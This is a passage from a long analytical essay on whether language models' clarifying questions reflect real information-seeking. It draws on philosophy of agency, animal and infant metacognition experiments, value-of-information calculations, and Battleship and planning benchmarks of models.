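Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about trained systems whose weights no longer change, as is usual for a language model in use. Kenton and colleagues consider the training process an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't consider the finished policy one. Butlin thinks the finished system still performs actions, because the right kind of learning explains them.

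Language models make this disagreement harder to settle. If the prompt mentions that the user is on a plane, a model may stop asking questions even though its weights have not changed. Strictly speaking, the prompt is just another input to a fixed policy, but Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because humans adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. It seems arbitrary to credit a person for this and not a model just because the model's new information is in its prompt.

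### Form, lookup tables and role play

Sceptics have three well-known arguments that a system can ask fluent questions without wanting or understanding anything. The first comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), in which the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they explained in terms of what speakers intend to communicate. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then impersonates one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander is facing a bear and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" to anything. It could also send the question "This Friday or next?" without knowing what a Friday is.

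This argument applies best to systems that have received only text. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are agents, describe newer models that process images and audio alongside words. An agent with a booking tool also gets an error when the restaurant is closed. A defender of Bender and Koller could reply that all of this still reaches the model as symbols. But seeking information may not require a full grasp of meaning. A bacterium can explore without language, and a booking system may need only to distinguish two dates and act differently for each.

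Timaite and Castelle object on different grounds. They compare Bender and Koller's argument to Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who understands no Chinese produces correct Chinese by following English instructions. They say both arguments assume that intention is something inside an individual, and they reject that assumption.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation up to a certain length and store them all in a machine. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. It would print "This Friday or next?" only when the date was missing, and move on when the user supplied it. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block thought the machine obviously had no intelligence of its own. If he is right, conversational behaviour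 alone cannot prove that a system wants to know anything, however the system was trained.

No such machine could exist, though, and a language model is far too small to be one. GPT-3, the 2020 model that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, so a 20-token exchange could take about 10⁹⁴ forms. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sensible exchanges, more than 500 million for each of the model's 175 billion adjustable numbers. The model therefore has to work out most of its replies from features that many conversations share. This calculation does not identify those features or rule out memorisation of common exchanges. The model could well have memorised a question as ordinary as "This Friday or next?", which is a reason to test with unusual questions.

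In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The character may want to know the date even though the model has no wants, much as an actor who says "Who's there?" on stage is not curious. They illustrated this with a guessing game in which a model claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with the clues it has given, because it never settled on one.

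Barandiaran and Almendros also observe that GPT keeps no hidden memory from one step to the next and has only the text so far to go on. Any wish to know the date would have to be rebuilt from the transcript at every step. That seems to me less damaging than it first appears, because an amnesiac who writes "find out which Friday" in a notebook, and follows the note each time she reads it, is still trying to find out.

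Role play can also have real effects. Shanahan and his co-authors accept that someone tricked into sending money would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a part. Likewise, if a system playing a careful assistant asks for the date and then books for that evening, it has done what a careful assistant does. On the role-play view, however, this behavior may be unstable, because a model that plays a careful assistant in one conversation might play a careless one in another and no longer ask such questions.

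### Is "agency or learned pattern" a real choice?

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives a reason to think a question can be both an agent's act and a pattern picked up in training, though these objections suggest a choice between the two. Dretske argued that learning allows what a creature thinks, and not just the chemistry of its brain, to explain what it does.

Butlin illustrates the argument with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. At first this state has no particular connection with pecking. The bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty, and gradually comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The state comes to control pecking because it occurs when red pellets are in view. Dretske held that from then on the state represents red pellets, and that this helps to explain why the bird pecks.

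If this is right, an action requires a history of learning, so "it only learned to do that" is no objection to calling something an action. Dennett questioned this requirement, asking why evolution or design could not take the place of learning. Butlin replies that a thermostat and a plant whose flowers change colour in summer would then also count as agents. Even if Dennett is right, his objection gives no reason to think that learning rules out agency.

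Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, however. Butlin points out that AlexNet meets them even though it pursues no goal. It learned to output "panda" because one of its internal states correlated with pictures of pandas. He therefore also requires that a system be sensitive to the consequences of its outputs.

The contrast between agency and learned pattern-following still partly holds. Suppose an internal state makes a model ask "This Friday or next?" In the training conversations, that state might have correlated with a missing date or with a booking request that contained a weekday. These usually occurred together, so the model could have learned to connect the question to either. Both would be learned patterns, but the question depends on a gap in the model's information only if the state tracks missing dates. In that case, the model would not ask when the user has already mentioned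 the 16th, whereas a model with a habit of responding to weekdays would ask anyway, even though the same habit looks sensible when the date is missing.

Some cases are intermediate, such as a system that learned the value of asking but cannot recalculate it. Finding out what a system's questions depend on is therefore more informative than deciding whether to call it an agent.

### Six tests

The following tests change the circumstances in which a system might ask a question and check whether its asking changes. Passing them does not prove agency, because a hand-written rule could pass almost any one of them, and Block's machine would pass them all in any conversation it had stored. Failure is not decisive either, because a system may not use an ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that most of the models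 they tested did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. The tests also do not check whether a system has norms of its own, which Barandiaran and colleagues require for agency.

1. Does asking track what is missing, and not surface wording? The tester can keep "Book us a table for Friday" unchanged and put the date in an earlier message, or remove the weekday and leave the date just as unclear. This serves Dretske's account, because it helps to show what the internal state behind the question represents. It also bears on Searle's condition that the speaker lacks the answer. A model with a more elaborate habit, which looks for dates anywhere in the conversation, could still pass.

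2. Does asking respond to stakes and cost? A large deposit should make the system more likely to ask, and a user who is busy giving a speech should make it less likely. This is a test of Dung's goal-directed control, and of whether something like Davidson's desire and belief lies behind the question. The deposit should appear in unfamiliar terms, since a model may have learned to ask whenever it encounters the word "nonrefundable".

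3. Does asking stop when the information arrives another way? If the calendar shows that the user is abroad this Friday, a system that wants the date has no further need to ask. One that asks to please raters might ask anyway. This is the closest test of Searle's sincerity condition, but Weizenbaum's 1967 program, which did not ask whether a globe was a sphere once the user had stated it, would pass.

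4. Is the answer used? The tester replies "next" in some runs and "this" in others, and checks which evening the system books. If the booking is the same either way, it is hard to maintain with Davidson that the system asked because it believed the answer would help. An ordinary web form also uses the answers it collects, so a pass means little without the other tests.

5. Does asking carry over to unfamiliar situations? The tester might invent a company that works in nine-day cycles and has two rest days in each, then ask the system to book dinner for "the rest day". Memorised exchanges would be little help. Success here serves Dennett's account, because it shows that assuming a goal predicts behaviour in cases where past conversations do not. A system might fail because it did not understand the calendar, so the tester should check that separately.

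6. Would asking change if it stopped helping? The tester can tell the system that the user cannot reply, or let it discover over several attempts that her answers are random. This is the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, and it also suits *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), which defines agency by the ability to model what different actions would lead to. It bears on Butlin's account too, although he would still want to know how the system was trained. A system that stops when told may be following a familiar instruction not to disturb people. It is more telling if the system stops after its questions have repeatedly failed, and looks for the date somewhere else.

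## How has the same dispute been tested in animals and young children?

Animals and infants cannot explain why they looked for something, so psychologists use experiments to test whether they want information or are following a habit. These experiments include versions of several of the six tests above, and researchers have argued about the results for more than twenty years.

### Looking before choosing

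In 2001 the psychologists Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter published an experiment that made information-seeking easy to observe. An experimenter put food in one of two tubes on a platform beyond an ape's reach. Sometimes the ape watched, and sometimes a screen blocked its view. The experimenter then pushed the platform up to the cage and let the ape touch one tube. The ape got the food only if it chose correctly. The tubes pointed towards the cage, so the ape could bend down and look inside before choosing. Looking was useful mainly to an ape that had not seen where the food went.

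Three chimpanzees and three orangutans took part. They looked more often when they had not seen where the food went, and five of the six looked on the very first trial of this kind. They also looked more when they had to wait five seconds before choosing, perhaps because the wait stopped them from grabbing at a tube immediately. Call and Carpenter then tried three tubes with 11 chimpanzees and with 12 children aged about two and a half, who were looking for stickers or small toys. Both groups again looked more when they had not seen the hiding. On those trials, looking improved their choices considerably:

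| Participants | Tubes | Correct after looking | Correct without looking | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 apes | 2 | 83% | 45% | 50% |
| 11 chimpanzees | 3 | 82% | 46% | 33% |
| 12 children | 3 | 97% | 30% | 33% |

Three of the 11 chimpanzees never looked into the tubes. Those that did look checked another tube about half the time after finding the food with their first look, whereas the children almost always stopped. Call and Carpenter compared the extra looks to a traveller checking again for her packed passport before leaving, since checking takes little effort and a mistake would have serious consequences. This explanation is plausible, but an ape that simply enjoyed looking through tubes would behave the same way.

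Hampton, Zivin and Murray (2004), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) discriminate between knowing and not knowing*, gave monkeys a choice of four tubes, one of which held food, so a guess would succeed only a quarter of the time. Most of the monkeys chose without looking inside the tubes when they had seen the food go in, but often looked first when they had not, which made their choices more accurate. However, they started looking only after extensive training, including early experiences that encouraged them to look inside the tubes.

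In similar experiments, capuchin monkeys looked whether or not they had seen the item being hidden. Their habit of looking was apparent only when they already had the information, as with a booking system's habit of asking about any weekday.

### Could a simple rule explain the looking?

An ape could produce the main result by following the rule "search until you see food". If it had watched the experimenter put the food in a tube, it would already have seen food and would not search. Call and Carpenter therefore looked for cases in which an ape chose the right tube without seeing the food inside. In the two-tube experiment, apes that first looked into an empty tube chose the other one without checking it 27% of the time. With three tubes, chimpanzees that had found two empty chose the third without checking it only 14% of the time, and the children did so 5% of the time.

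These choices are weak evidence that some apes could work out where the food was, because with only two tubes, an ape that just avoids empty ones will choose correctly without inferring anything. The low rates are not strong evidence against inference either, because looking into one more tube took almost no effort.

Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong*, varied the effort needed to look, the delay, the quality of the food and the clues to its location. The 26 gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked less when it took more effort or when a noise had indicated which tube held the food. They looked more after a longer delay or when the food was better, even though they usually chose correctly if they had seen the food being hidden. The rule "search until you see food" does not predict these changes. An ape that considered what it could lose by choosing wrongly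 would behave this way, although better food might also make an ape look more simply because it was excited.

Monkeys have given less consistent results. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024) reports that, in a version of the task, some macaques looked less when looking took more effort and others looked more when the food was better. Only one animal did both, and neither effect was evident in the group as a whole.

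Another possible explanation is response competition, in which remembering where the food is creates a strong impulse to reach for that tube. Without the memory, no impulse to reach is strong enough to determine what the animal does, so it looks around by default. Its looking would then depend on whether it remembered the location, but it would not need to have learned a rule about food, recognise that anything was missing, or expect looking to help.

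Laurie Santos and her colleagues tested whether rhesus monkeys look only when there is something to see. They joined two cylinders so that a monkey could look into both from the middle. The control was a single tube with no central opening. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don't Know Something?* reports that the monkeys rarely approached the middle of this tube, even when they had not seen which end the food went into. This is hard to explain if monkeys automatically go to the middle whenever they have no memory of where the food went. But they might have learned long before the experiment that openings are worth looking into, so the control does not show that they were thinking about what they knew.

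### Monkeys that decline to answer

Another kind of experiment lets an animal avoid a decision instead of gathering information. For example, a monkey must judge whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. A correct answer earns food, and a wrong one brings a boring pause. The monkey can also skip to the next trial. Macaques skip most often when the pattern is hardest to classify. Many researchers took this as a sign that the monkeys know when they are uncertain.

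Ordinary learning from rewards could have the same result. Suppose a monkey gets 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for skipping. Its answers to an easy pattern are nearly always right and average close to 1, while its answers to a pattern on the boundary are wrong half the time and average 0. A learner that always picks the response with the highest average will answer the easy pattern and skip the hard one. It needs to store only what each response has usually earned, not whether it feels sure. In 2008 Smith, Beran and colleagues used formal models to confirm that this was a problem for existing studies, especially those that directly rewarded the "uncertain" response.

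In a 2010 experiment, Justin Couchman and colleagues withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials, so that monkeys could not easily connect a particular pattern with a reward or a pause. The monkeys still skipped the hardest patterns. Le Pelley (2012) then showed in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* that a simple reinforcement learning model could reproduce this result too. For instance, such a model can still apply what it has already learned to similar patterns when feedback is delayed. This does not prove that monkeys learn the same way, but it means that skipping hard trials is not enough to show that they know they are uncertain.

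The same difficulty applies to the tube experiments. Looking leads to food more often than guessing does, so an animal could learn to look just as the booking learner in the previous section came to value asking at 0.8. Call and Carpenter argued that gradual trial and error did not fit their results, because some chimpanzees that did not look at first suddenly began to look and then continued. But they acknowledged that this sudden change could be either insight or rapid learning by association.

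In another design, the animal decides whether to take a test before the test appears. There is no difficult picture on the screen yet, so the animal cannot simply be avoiding a picture that has brought bad results. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories. For example, they tend to decline a memory test after a longer interval, or when the experimenter never showed them anything to remember. These results make it more likely that the decision depends on the state of the monkey's memory, but a monkey might have learned to respond to a weak memory without thinking of it as weak.

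### Infants who ask for help

In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) adapted the skipping experiment for 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, closed a curtain for 3 to 12 seconds, then let the infant point to a box. In "impossible" trials, the curtain hid the boxes while the experimenter placed the toy. Half of the infants learned, in two practice trials, that their parent would push the correct box forward if they looked the parent in the eye. The other infants did not learn this, and their parents did not respond if they looked.

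Infants who could ask for help were right 66% of the time when they pointed, compared with 56% for a control group that could not ask. Both groups pointed correctly in about the same share of all trials, so the infants who could ask were more accurate because they made fewer mistakes. If they had asked at random, they would have given up correct answers as well as wrong ones. They also asked more often in impossible trials and after longer delays. Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask never did, and these infants were right 56% of the time, the same as the control group.

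Goupil and colleagues considered whether the infants had just learned to avoid trials that went badly. They think this is unlikely, because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and infants did not ask for help more often as the session went on. This is good reason to doubt that the infants learned when to ask during the experiment, but by 20 months an infant has had many chances to learn that turning to a parent helps when she is stuck.

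The researchers also checked for response competition. If infants automatically turn to a parent when they cannot remember, the control infants should have looked at their parents more on harder trials, but they did not. This is evidence against an automatic response that all infants share. However, the control infants had not learned that looking at the parent would bring help. The other infants might have learned during practice to look at the parent by default when no answer came to mind.

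The statistical evidence is modest. If being able to ask made no difference, a gap in accuracy this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers excluded another 51 infants, 21 of them for not pointing during training.

More importantly, the parent helped by pushing the right box forward, which gave the infant the toy. An infant could have wanted the toy without caring where it had been. *I don't know but I know who to ask* (2020) comes closer to testing a desire for information. Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found that 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed adult only when they needed information, which was when it was unclear what someone was referring to.

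Goupil and colleagues also conclude that, because infants communicate their uncertainty, they consciously experience it. This goes further than their results support, because a look can reveal uncertainty to a parent without being intended to communicate it, much as a yawn reveals tiredness.

### A parrot's question

The best-known report of an animal asking a question in words is about Alex, an African grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained to name objects, colours and shapes. In 1980, according to Pepperberg, Alex saw himself in a mirror and asked one of her students "What color?" The student told him he was grey, and he learned the word after she had repeated the answer several times. People often retell this as the only time an animal has asked a question about itself.

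The anecdote about Alex asking "What color?" at a mirror describes one bird on one occasion. His trainers had asked him the same question about a great many objects, so he could have learned to say it whenever he saw something new. Nobody checked whether he said it more often about colours he could not name, which would have helped to show whether he said it to find something out. Learning "grey" afterwards does not settle the matter, because people also taught him words he had not asked for by repeating them in front of him. Even if he wanted to know the colour of the bird in the mirror, he might not have realised that the bird was him.

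### Curiosity without self-knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally described curiosity as a desire to know. Haziza (2022), who defends this view, sets out a common objection to it. A desire to know is about one's own state of knowledge, but many animals seem curious even though they cannot think about such states.

Peter Carruthers avoids the problem by treating curiosity as a basic attitude with a question as its content. In *Comparative Metacognition* (2019), Carruthers and Williams apply this to the tube experiments. A monkey that has not seen where the food went enters a state whose content is "where the food is". This state makes it search until it acquires a belief that answers the question, such as "the food is in B". Its failure to find the answer in memory triggers the search, but the monkey does not need to represent that failure by thinking "I don't know where the food is".

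Carruthers and Williams offer a different explanation from Le Pelley's. They accept that monkeys and apes make flexible decisions, and deny only that these decisions require metacognition, meaning thoughts about one's own thoughts. They explain skipping hard trials as a response to risk. The monkey skips because it expects that answering will probably lead to a boring pause. Capuchins at first made little sensible use of the option to skip, which some researchers took as evidence that they lack metacognition. But those tests had two possible answers, so guessing worked half the time. When experimenters raised the number to six, guessing worked less than 20% of the time, and the capuchins began to skip when it was useful. This suggests that they had earlier been willing to risk guessing.

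Carruthers and Williams also cite a 2019 study of adults they ran with Toby Nicholson and others. It compared how well people did on a skipping task like the monkeys' with how accurately they judged their confidence in their answers. If both tasks draw on knowledge of one's own uncertainty, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. The correlation was close to zero among both autistic and non-autistic participants. Autistic participants did as well as the others at skipping but worse at judging their confidence. This is evidence that people can respond well to uncertainty without using the ability they use to report it, though Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that people might have two separate forms of metacognition.

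Researchers who find metacognition in these results often mean something simpler than a thought like "I don't know". Louise Goupil and the philosopher Joëlle Proust proposed in 2023 that a signal of needing information produces a feeling, which drives the search. An animal could have this feeling without any concept of knowledge. The signal would still be about the animal's own state, which gives these researchers some reason to call it metacognition.

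Carruthers has since moved closer to this position. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* describes his 2021 suggestion that the brain might have a separate signal for ignorance, which competes with the signals for possible answers. This would explain why curiosity often begins at once, before an attempt to recognise something has had time to fail. The signal represents ignorance only in the sense that it carries information about ignorance and has the function of doing so. *The Motoric Theory* accepts such signals but doubts that feelings of curiosity explain information-seeking. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about what counts as metacognition, not about whether animals can detect that they lack information.

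### Wanting information and knowing that one lacks it

Wanting information is different from knowing that one lacks it, though people often treat the two as one question. On Carruthers's account, the monkey looking into a tube wants to find out where the food is but has no thought about its own ignorance. A student who skips an exam question may know that she doesn't know the answer and not care what it is. The tube experiments are mainly evidence about wanting information, while the skipping experiments are evidence about detecting uncertainty, since an animal that skips a trial learns nothing about the right answer.

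There is also evidence that animals want information they cannot use. Carruthers and Williams describe experiments in which pigeons and monkeys chose to learn a few seconds early whether food was coming, although this did not make the food more likely. The pigeons gave up a significant part of their food to do so. Perhaps they liked the early signal because they associated it with food, but they were not choosing it to get more food. Pigeons could behave this way without knowing that they are ignorant.

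To show that a creature knows it is ignorant, experimenters would need evidence that it can use the same information about its own state in different tasks, for example by searching in one, declining a test in another and betting less on its answer in a third. Even this would not show that it has a concept of knowledge. Similarly, a booking system might check the calendar and then ask the user to find out the date, without representing that it does not know the date.

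*The Motoric Theory* suggests that curiosity may not require an inner question. Young rats in a new maze become gradually less curious as they learn its layout. This is hard to explain if they are asking "what is around here", since even one fact about the maze would seem to answer that question. The paper proposes that a sense of ignorance makes investigative actions such as approaching and sniffing attractive, and that learning something is rewarding.

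The paper applies this to children learning to ask questions. A parent reading a story asks "What will little-bear do?" and turns the page, which satisfies the child's curiosity. The child learns to associate such questions with finding things out and begins to ask them when she is curious. If this is right, her question is a learned pattern, copied from an adult and strengthened by reward, but she also asks it because she wants to know what happens next.

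## When is a question worth asking, and do language models ask such questions?

A child who asks what little-bear will do next may want the answer for its own sake. An assistant's question takes up the user's time, so it should also be useful. It isn't useful if the assistant learns little from the answer, or learns a lot but does what it would have done anyway. Information theory can measure how much the asker learns from an answer, and decision theory can measure how much the answer helps the asker act.

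### How much an answer tells the asker

Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

For *N* equally likely possibilities, this comes to log₂ *N*. If a user could have any of ten restaurants in mind, all equally likely, the booking system starts with log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of uncertainty.

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

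EIG = *H*(now) − Σ P(answer) × *H*(after that answer)

Suppose the system asks "Is it Luigi's?" A "yes" has a 10% chance and would leave no uncertainty. A "no" has a 90% chance and would leave nine restaurants, or 3.17 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.85 bits, so the question reduces uncertainty by 0.47 bits on average. Asking "Is it one of these five?" leaves five restaurants whatever the answer, which reduces uncertainty by 1 bit.

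When the answerer makes no mistakes, there is a shortcut for yes/no questions. The gain equals the binary entropy of *p*, the chance of a "yes":

*H*_b(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the asker already knows the answer.

Real answerers do make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability ε, the chance of hearing "yes" becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*, and the gain is

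EIG = *H*_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − *H*_b(ε)

The second term subtracts the part of the answer's unpredictability that comes from the user's mistakes. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten, the best possible yes/no question yields 0.53 bits instead of 1, and "Is it Luigi's?" yields only 0.21. If the user answers by tossing a coin, no question yields any information.

### How much an answer is worth

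Information gain leaves out what the asker will do with the answer. The value of information puts this in. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models that must choose between asking and acting. Let *V* be the expected result of the best action available, given what the system currently believes. Then

VoI = Σ P(answer) × *V*(after that answer) − *V*(now)

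and the system should ask only if this exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user means this Friday, a wrong booking loses the system 10 points, and asking a question loses it 1. If the system books this Friday without asking, it will be wrong 30% of the time and lose 3 points on average. If it asks and the user answers correctly, it loses 1 point and books the right evening. The answer is worth 3 points, so asking leaves the system 2 points better off on average. At 90% confidence, booking without asking also loses 1 point on average, so above 90% the system should book without asking.

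The 90% threshold depends entirely on the costs. If a deposit raises the cost of a wrong booking to 50, the system should ask until it is 98% sure. If a wrong booking costs only 2, because the restaurant will move it, the system should never ask, since guessing between the two Fridays costs no more on average than asking. The question's information gain is 0.88 bits in all these cases. Dong and colleagues therefore object to systems that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, since someone has to find a new level for every task.

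A question can also gain a full bit of information and be worth nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dinner is for a birthday, and the restaurant treats all its guests alike. Asking "Is it a birthday?" gains 1 bit, but the system will book the same table either way. If the same action is best after every possible answer, the average *V* after the answer equals *V* before it, so subtracting the 1 for asking leaves the system worse off by 1.

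Unreliable answers can have the same effect. If the system assigns a 92% probability to this Friday and the user misspeaks one time in ten, an answer of "next" would lower that probability only to 56%, and the system would still book this Friday. Asking would provide about 0.18 bits of information on average, but neither answer would change the booking.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this way of thinking about questions to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966, long before language models. The paper also points out that it implies timing matters. Learning the right evening is worth much less once the system has paid a nonrefundable deposit for the wrong one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes permission among the things an answer can change. A system that knows which table the user would like may still have good reason to ask whether it may spend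 her money.

### Questions as programs

To calculate a question's information gain, researchers need to know every possibility and what the answer would be in each. The game Battleship makes this feasible. In *Question Asking as Program Generation*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017) studied 605 questions from 40 people. Each person saw 18 partly revealed boards with three hidden ships and could ask one question per board, which had to have a one-word answer.

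Rothe and colleagues translated every question into a small program. "How long is the blue ship?" becomes a program that counts the blue tiles on a board. Running the program on every board still possible gives the probability of each answer, and the question's information gain is calculated from these probabilities. "Is the blue ship larger than itself?" is also a valid program, but its information gain is zero because it returns "no" on every board.

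Rothe and colleagues found that they needed both informativeness and simplicity to predict which questions people would ask. A player could ask for the length of the red ship, plus ten times the length of the blue one, plus a hundred times the length of the purple one. The answer "432" would reveal all three lengths at once. A computer could answer this easily, but a person would find it a nuisance, and the questions people asked were short. Rothe and colleagues noted that they had assumed the player only wants to identify the board, and that other goals would require measuring how much an answer helps to achieve them.

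Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024), in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, compared the same human questions with questions from language models. 97% of the human questions gained some information, with an average gain of 1.27 bits. (Gains above 1 bit were possible because players could ask for numbers, colours and positions.) GPT-4, a 2023 model, was given a text description of the board and examples of human questions. Only 59% of its questions gained any information, and the average gain was 0.77 bits. When the researchers sampled ten questions at a time from the model and used a program to pick the most informative, the selected questions beat the human average, but not the best human questions.

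### Collaborative Battleship

The same researchers then built a longer game in which a player must choose between asking and acting, described in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025). A Captain tries to sink four ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board, with at most 40 shots and 15 questions. A partner, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can answer only "yes" or "no", so the Captain can't simply ask where the ships are. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, taking turns in the two roles. They earned money for hits and lost some for misses.

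A language model translated each question into a Python program. For example, "Does E7 have a part of a ship?" became a program that looks up tile E7 and returns "true" if there is a ship there. About a billion boards are possible, too many to run every question on, so the researchers used a sample of boards that matched what the Captain had already uncovered. The share of the sample on which the program returned "true" served as *p* in the formula for an error-prone answerer, with ε set at 0.1. After each answer, boards that agreed with it kept nine tenths of their weight and the others kept one tenth, so boards that conflicted with an answer counted for less but were not ruled out.

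Three language models each played 54 games as Captain, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles the Captain found. A perfect game scores 1.

| Captain | Average gain per question (maximum 0.53 bits) | Questions with zero gain | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.62 |
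| Llama-4-Scout | 0.24 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.72 |

GPT-5's average question was as informative as one with about a one-in-three chance of a "yes", compared with about one in five for people and one in eight for Llama-4-Scout. GPT-5 therefore asked more informative questions than the average person in the study, and it also made better use of the answers. But not all the human players were trying to get information. Some wrote jokes or encouragement in the question box, and one Spotter gave a false answer that led the Captain straight to a ship.

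The questions with zero gain are the most direct evidence on whether asking depends on a gap in what the model knows. Llama-4-Scout asked "Is there a ship in row A?" on a board where every remaining possibility gave the same answer. One would expect a model that had learned what Battleship questions sound like to ask a normal question like this even when the answer could not tell the Captain anything new. But the model may also have misread the board, and a player who cannot tell which tiles are uncovered will ask redundant questions however much she wants to know the answers. When Grand and colleagues tested models as Spotters, who see the whole board, Llama-4-Scout answered only 62% of questions correctly and GPT-4o 68% when they had to answer directly.

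The number of questions is a poor measure of their quality. Human pairs who asked more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, but the two weaker models asked nearly all the questions they were allowed, mostly at the start of the game, and had the lowest scores. A player can also score well without asking good questions. A simple program that asked no questions and always shot at the tile most likely to hold a ship scored 0.61, about the same as people.

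### Choosing questions by calculation

Grand and colleagues then added three programs to help the models. One had the model write up to ten questions, calculated the gain of each and asked the best. Another chose the shots by calculating which hidden tile was most likely to hold a ship, given all the answers so far. A third decided whether to ask at all by comparing the chance of a hit now with the chance expected after an answer, which it reduced by 5% to favour acting sooner. This is a simple version of the value of information, with a hit as the goal and the reduction as the penalty for asking.

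Choosing the questions by calculation nearly doubled Llama-4-Scout's gain, to 0.47 bits, and reduced its zero-gain questions to 0.2%. GPT-4o's gain rose to 0.48 bits. Their targeting scores hardly improved, from 0.37 to 0.39 for Llama-4-Scout and from 0.45 to 0.47 for GPT-4o, probably because the models could not use the better answers to choose better shots. When a program chose Llama-4-Scout's shots and the model still chose its own questions, its score rose to 0.69. With all three programs, it scored 0.76 and beat people in 82% of matched comparisons and GPT-5 in 67%, at about a hundredth of GPT-5's cost.

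GPT-5 benefited little from this help. Choosing its questions by calculation raised their average gain from 0.47 to 0.50 bits, but its targeting score fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.70. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 "may already be employing effective versions of these strategies internally".

Performance improved in *Guess Who?* as well as in Battleship. In a version with 100 characters, eight yes/no questions and a single guess, choosing both the questions and the guess by calculation raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%. Singling out one of 100 equally likely characters takes 6.64 bits, and a yes/no question yields at most one bit, so a player could waste only one question.

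Dong and colleagues propose a method that also accounts for the stakes. They prompt a language model to estimate the probability of each possible user intention, write candidate questions, and predict how a user with each intention would reply. They then prompt it to update the probabilities for each predicted reply. An ordinary algorithm uses these estimates to calculate the value of each question, subtracts a penalty for asking it, and asks the question with the highest result. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the algorithm acts without asking.

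The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, so the same uncertainty justified more questions in the diagnosis game. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question, the method did at least as well as the best alternative, even when the researchers had tuned the alternative by hand for that combination. The results suggest that a model's stated probabilities are good enough to be useful. But the researchers supplied the rewards and penalties, and outside a game it is often hard to say how many questions are worth asking to avoid a wrong booking.

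### Do newer models ask about what matters?

Almost any fact about the board helps in Battleship, but in most practical tasks, many unknown facts make no difference. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether newer models can tell which ones matter. In their 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or assigning nurses, the model works from outdated records. A simulated person knows the missing facts but reveals them only when asked about something specific.

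In one task, the model plans shared rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, not 11:40 as the records state, which changes the best plan. The researchers call Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline a "twin" of this fact. It sounds equally important, but knowing it does not change the best plan.

They measure how much a fact matters by its regret. Every plan has a loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. For each plan, they compare the loss if the fact holds with the loss if it does not, and keep the larger. The regret is the smallest of these values across all plans. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0, and asking cannot help. In a task about blending sweets, a change in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The manager would want to know about the change, but the best recipe stays the same,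 so the fact has no value for the decision.

Regret also depends on what else the planner knows. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 when the planner has only the records, and 0.141 when it knows all the other missing facts. A system that judges each question on its own could therefore dismiss one that would become useful later.

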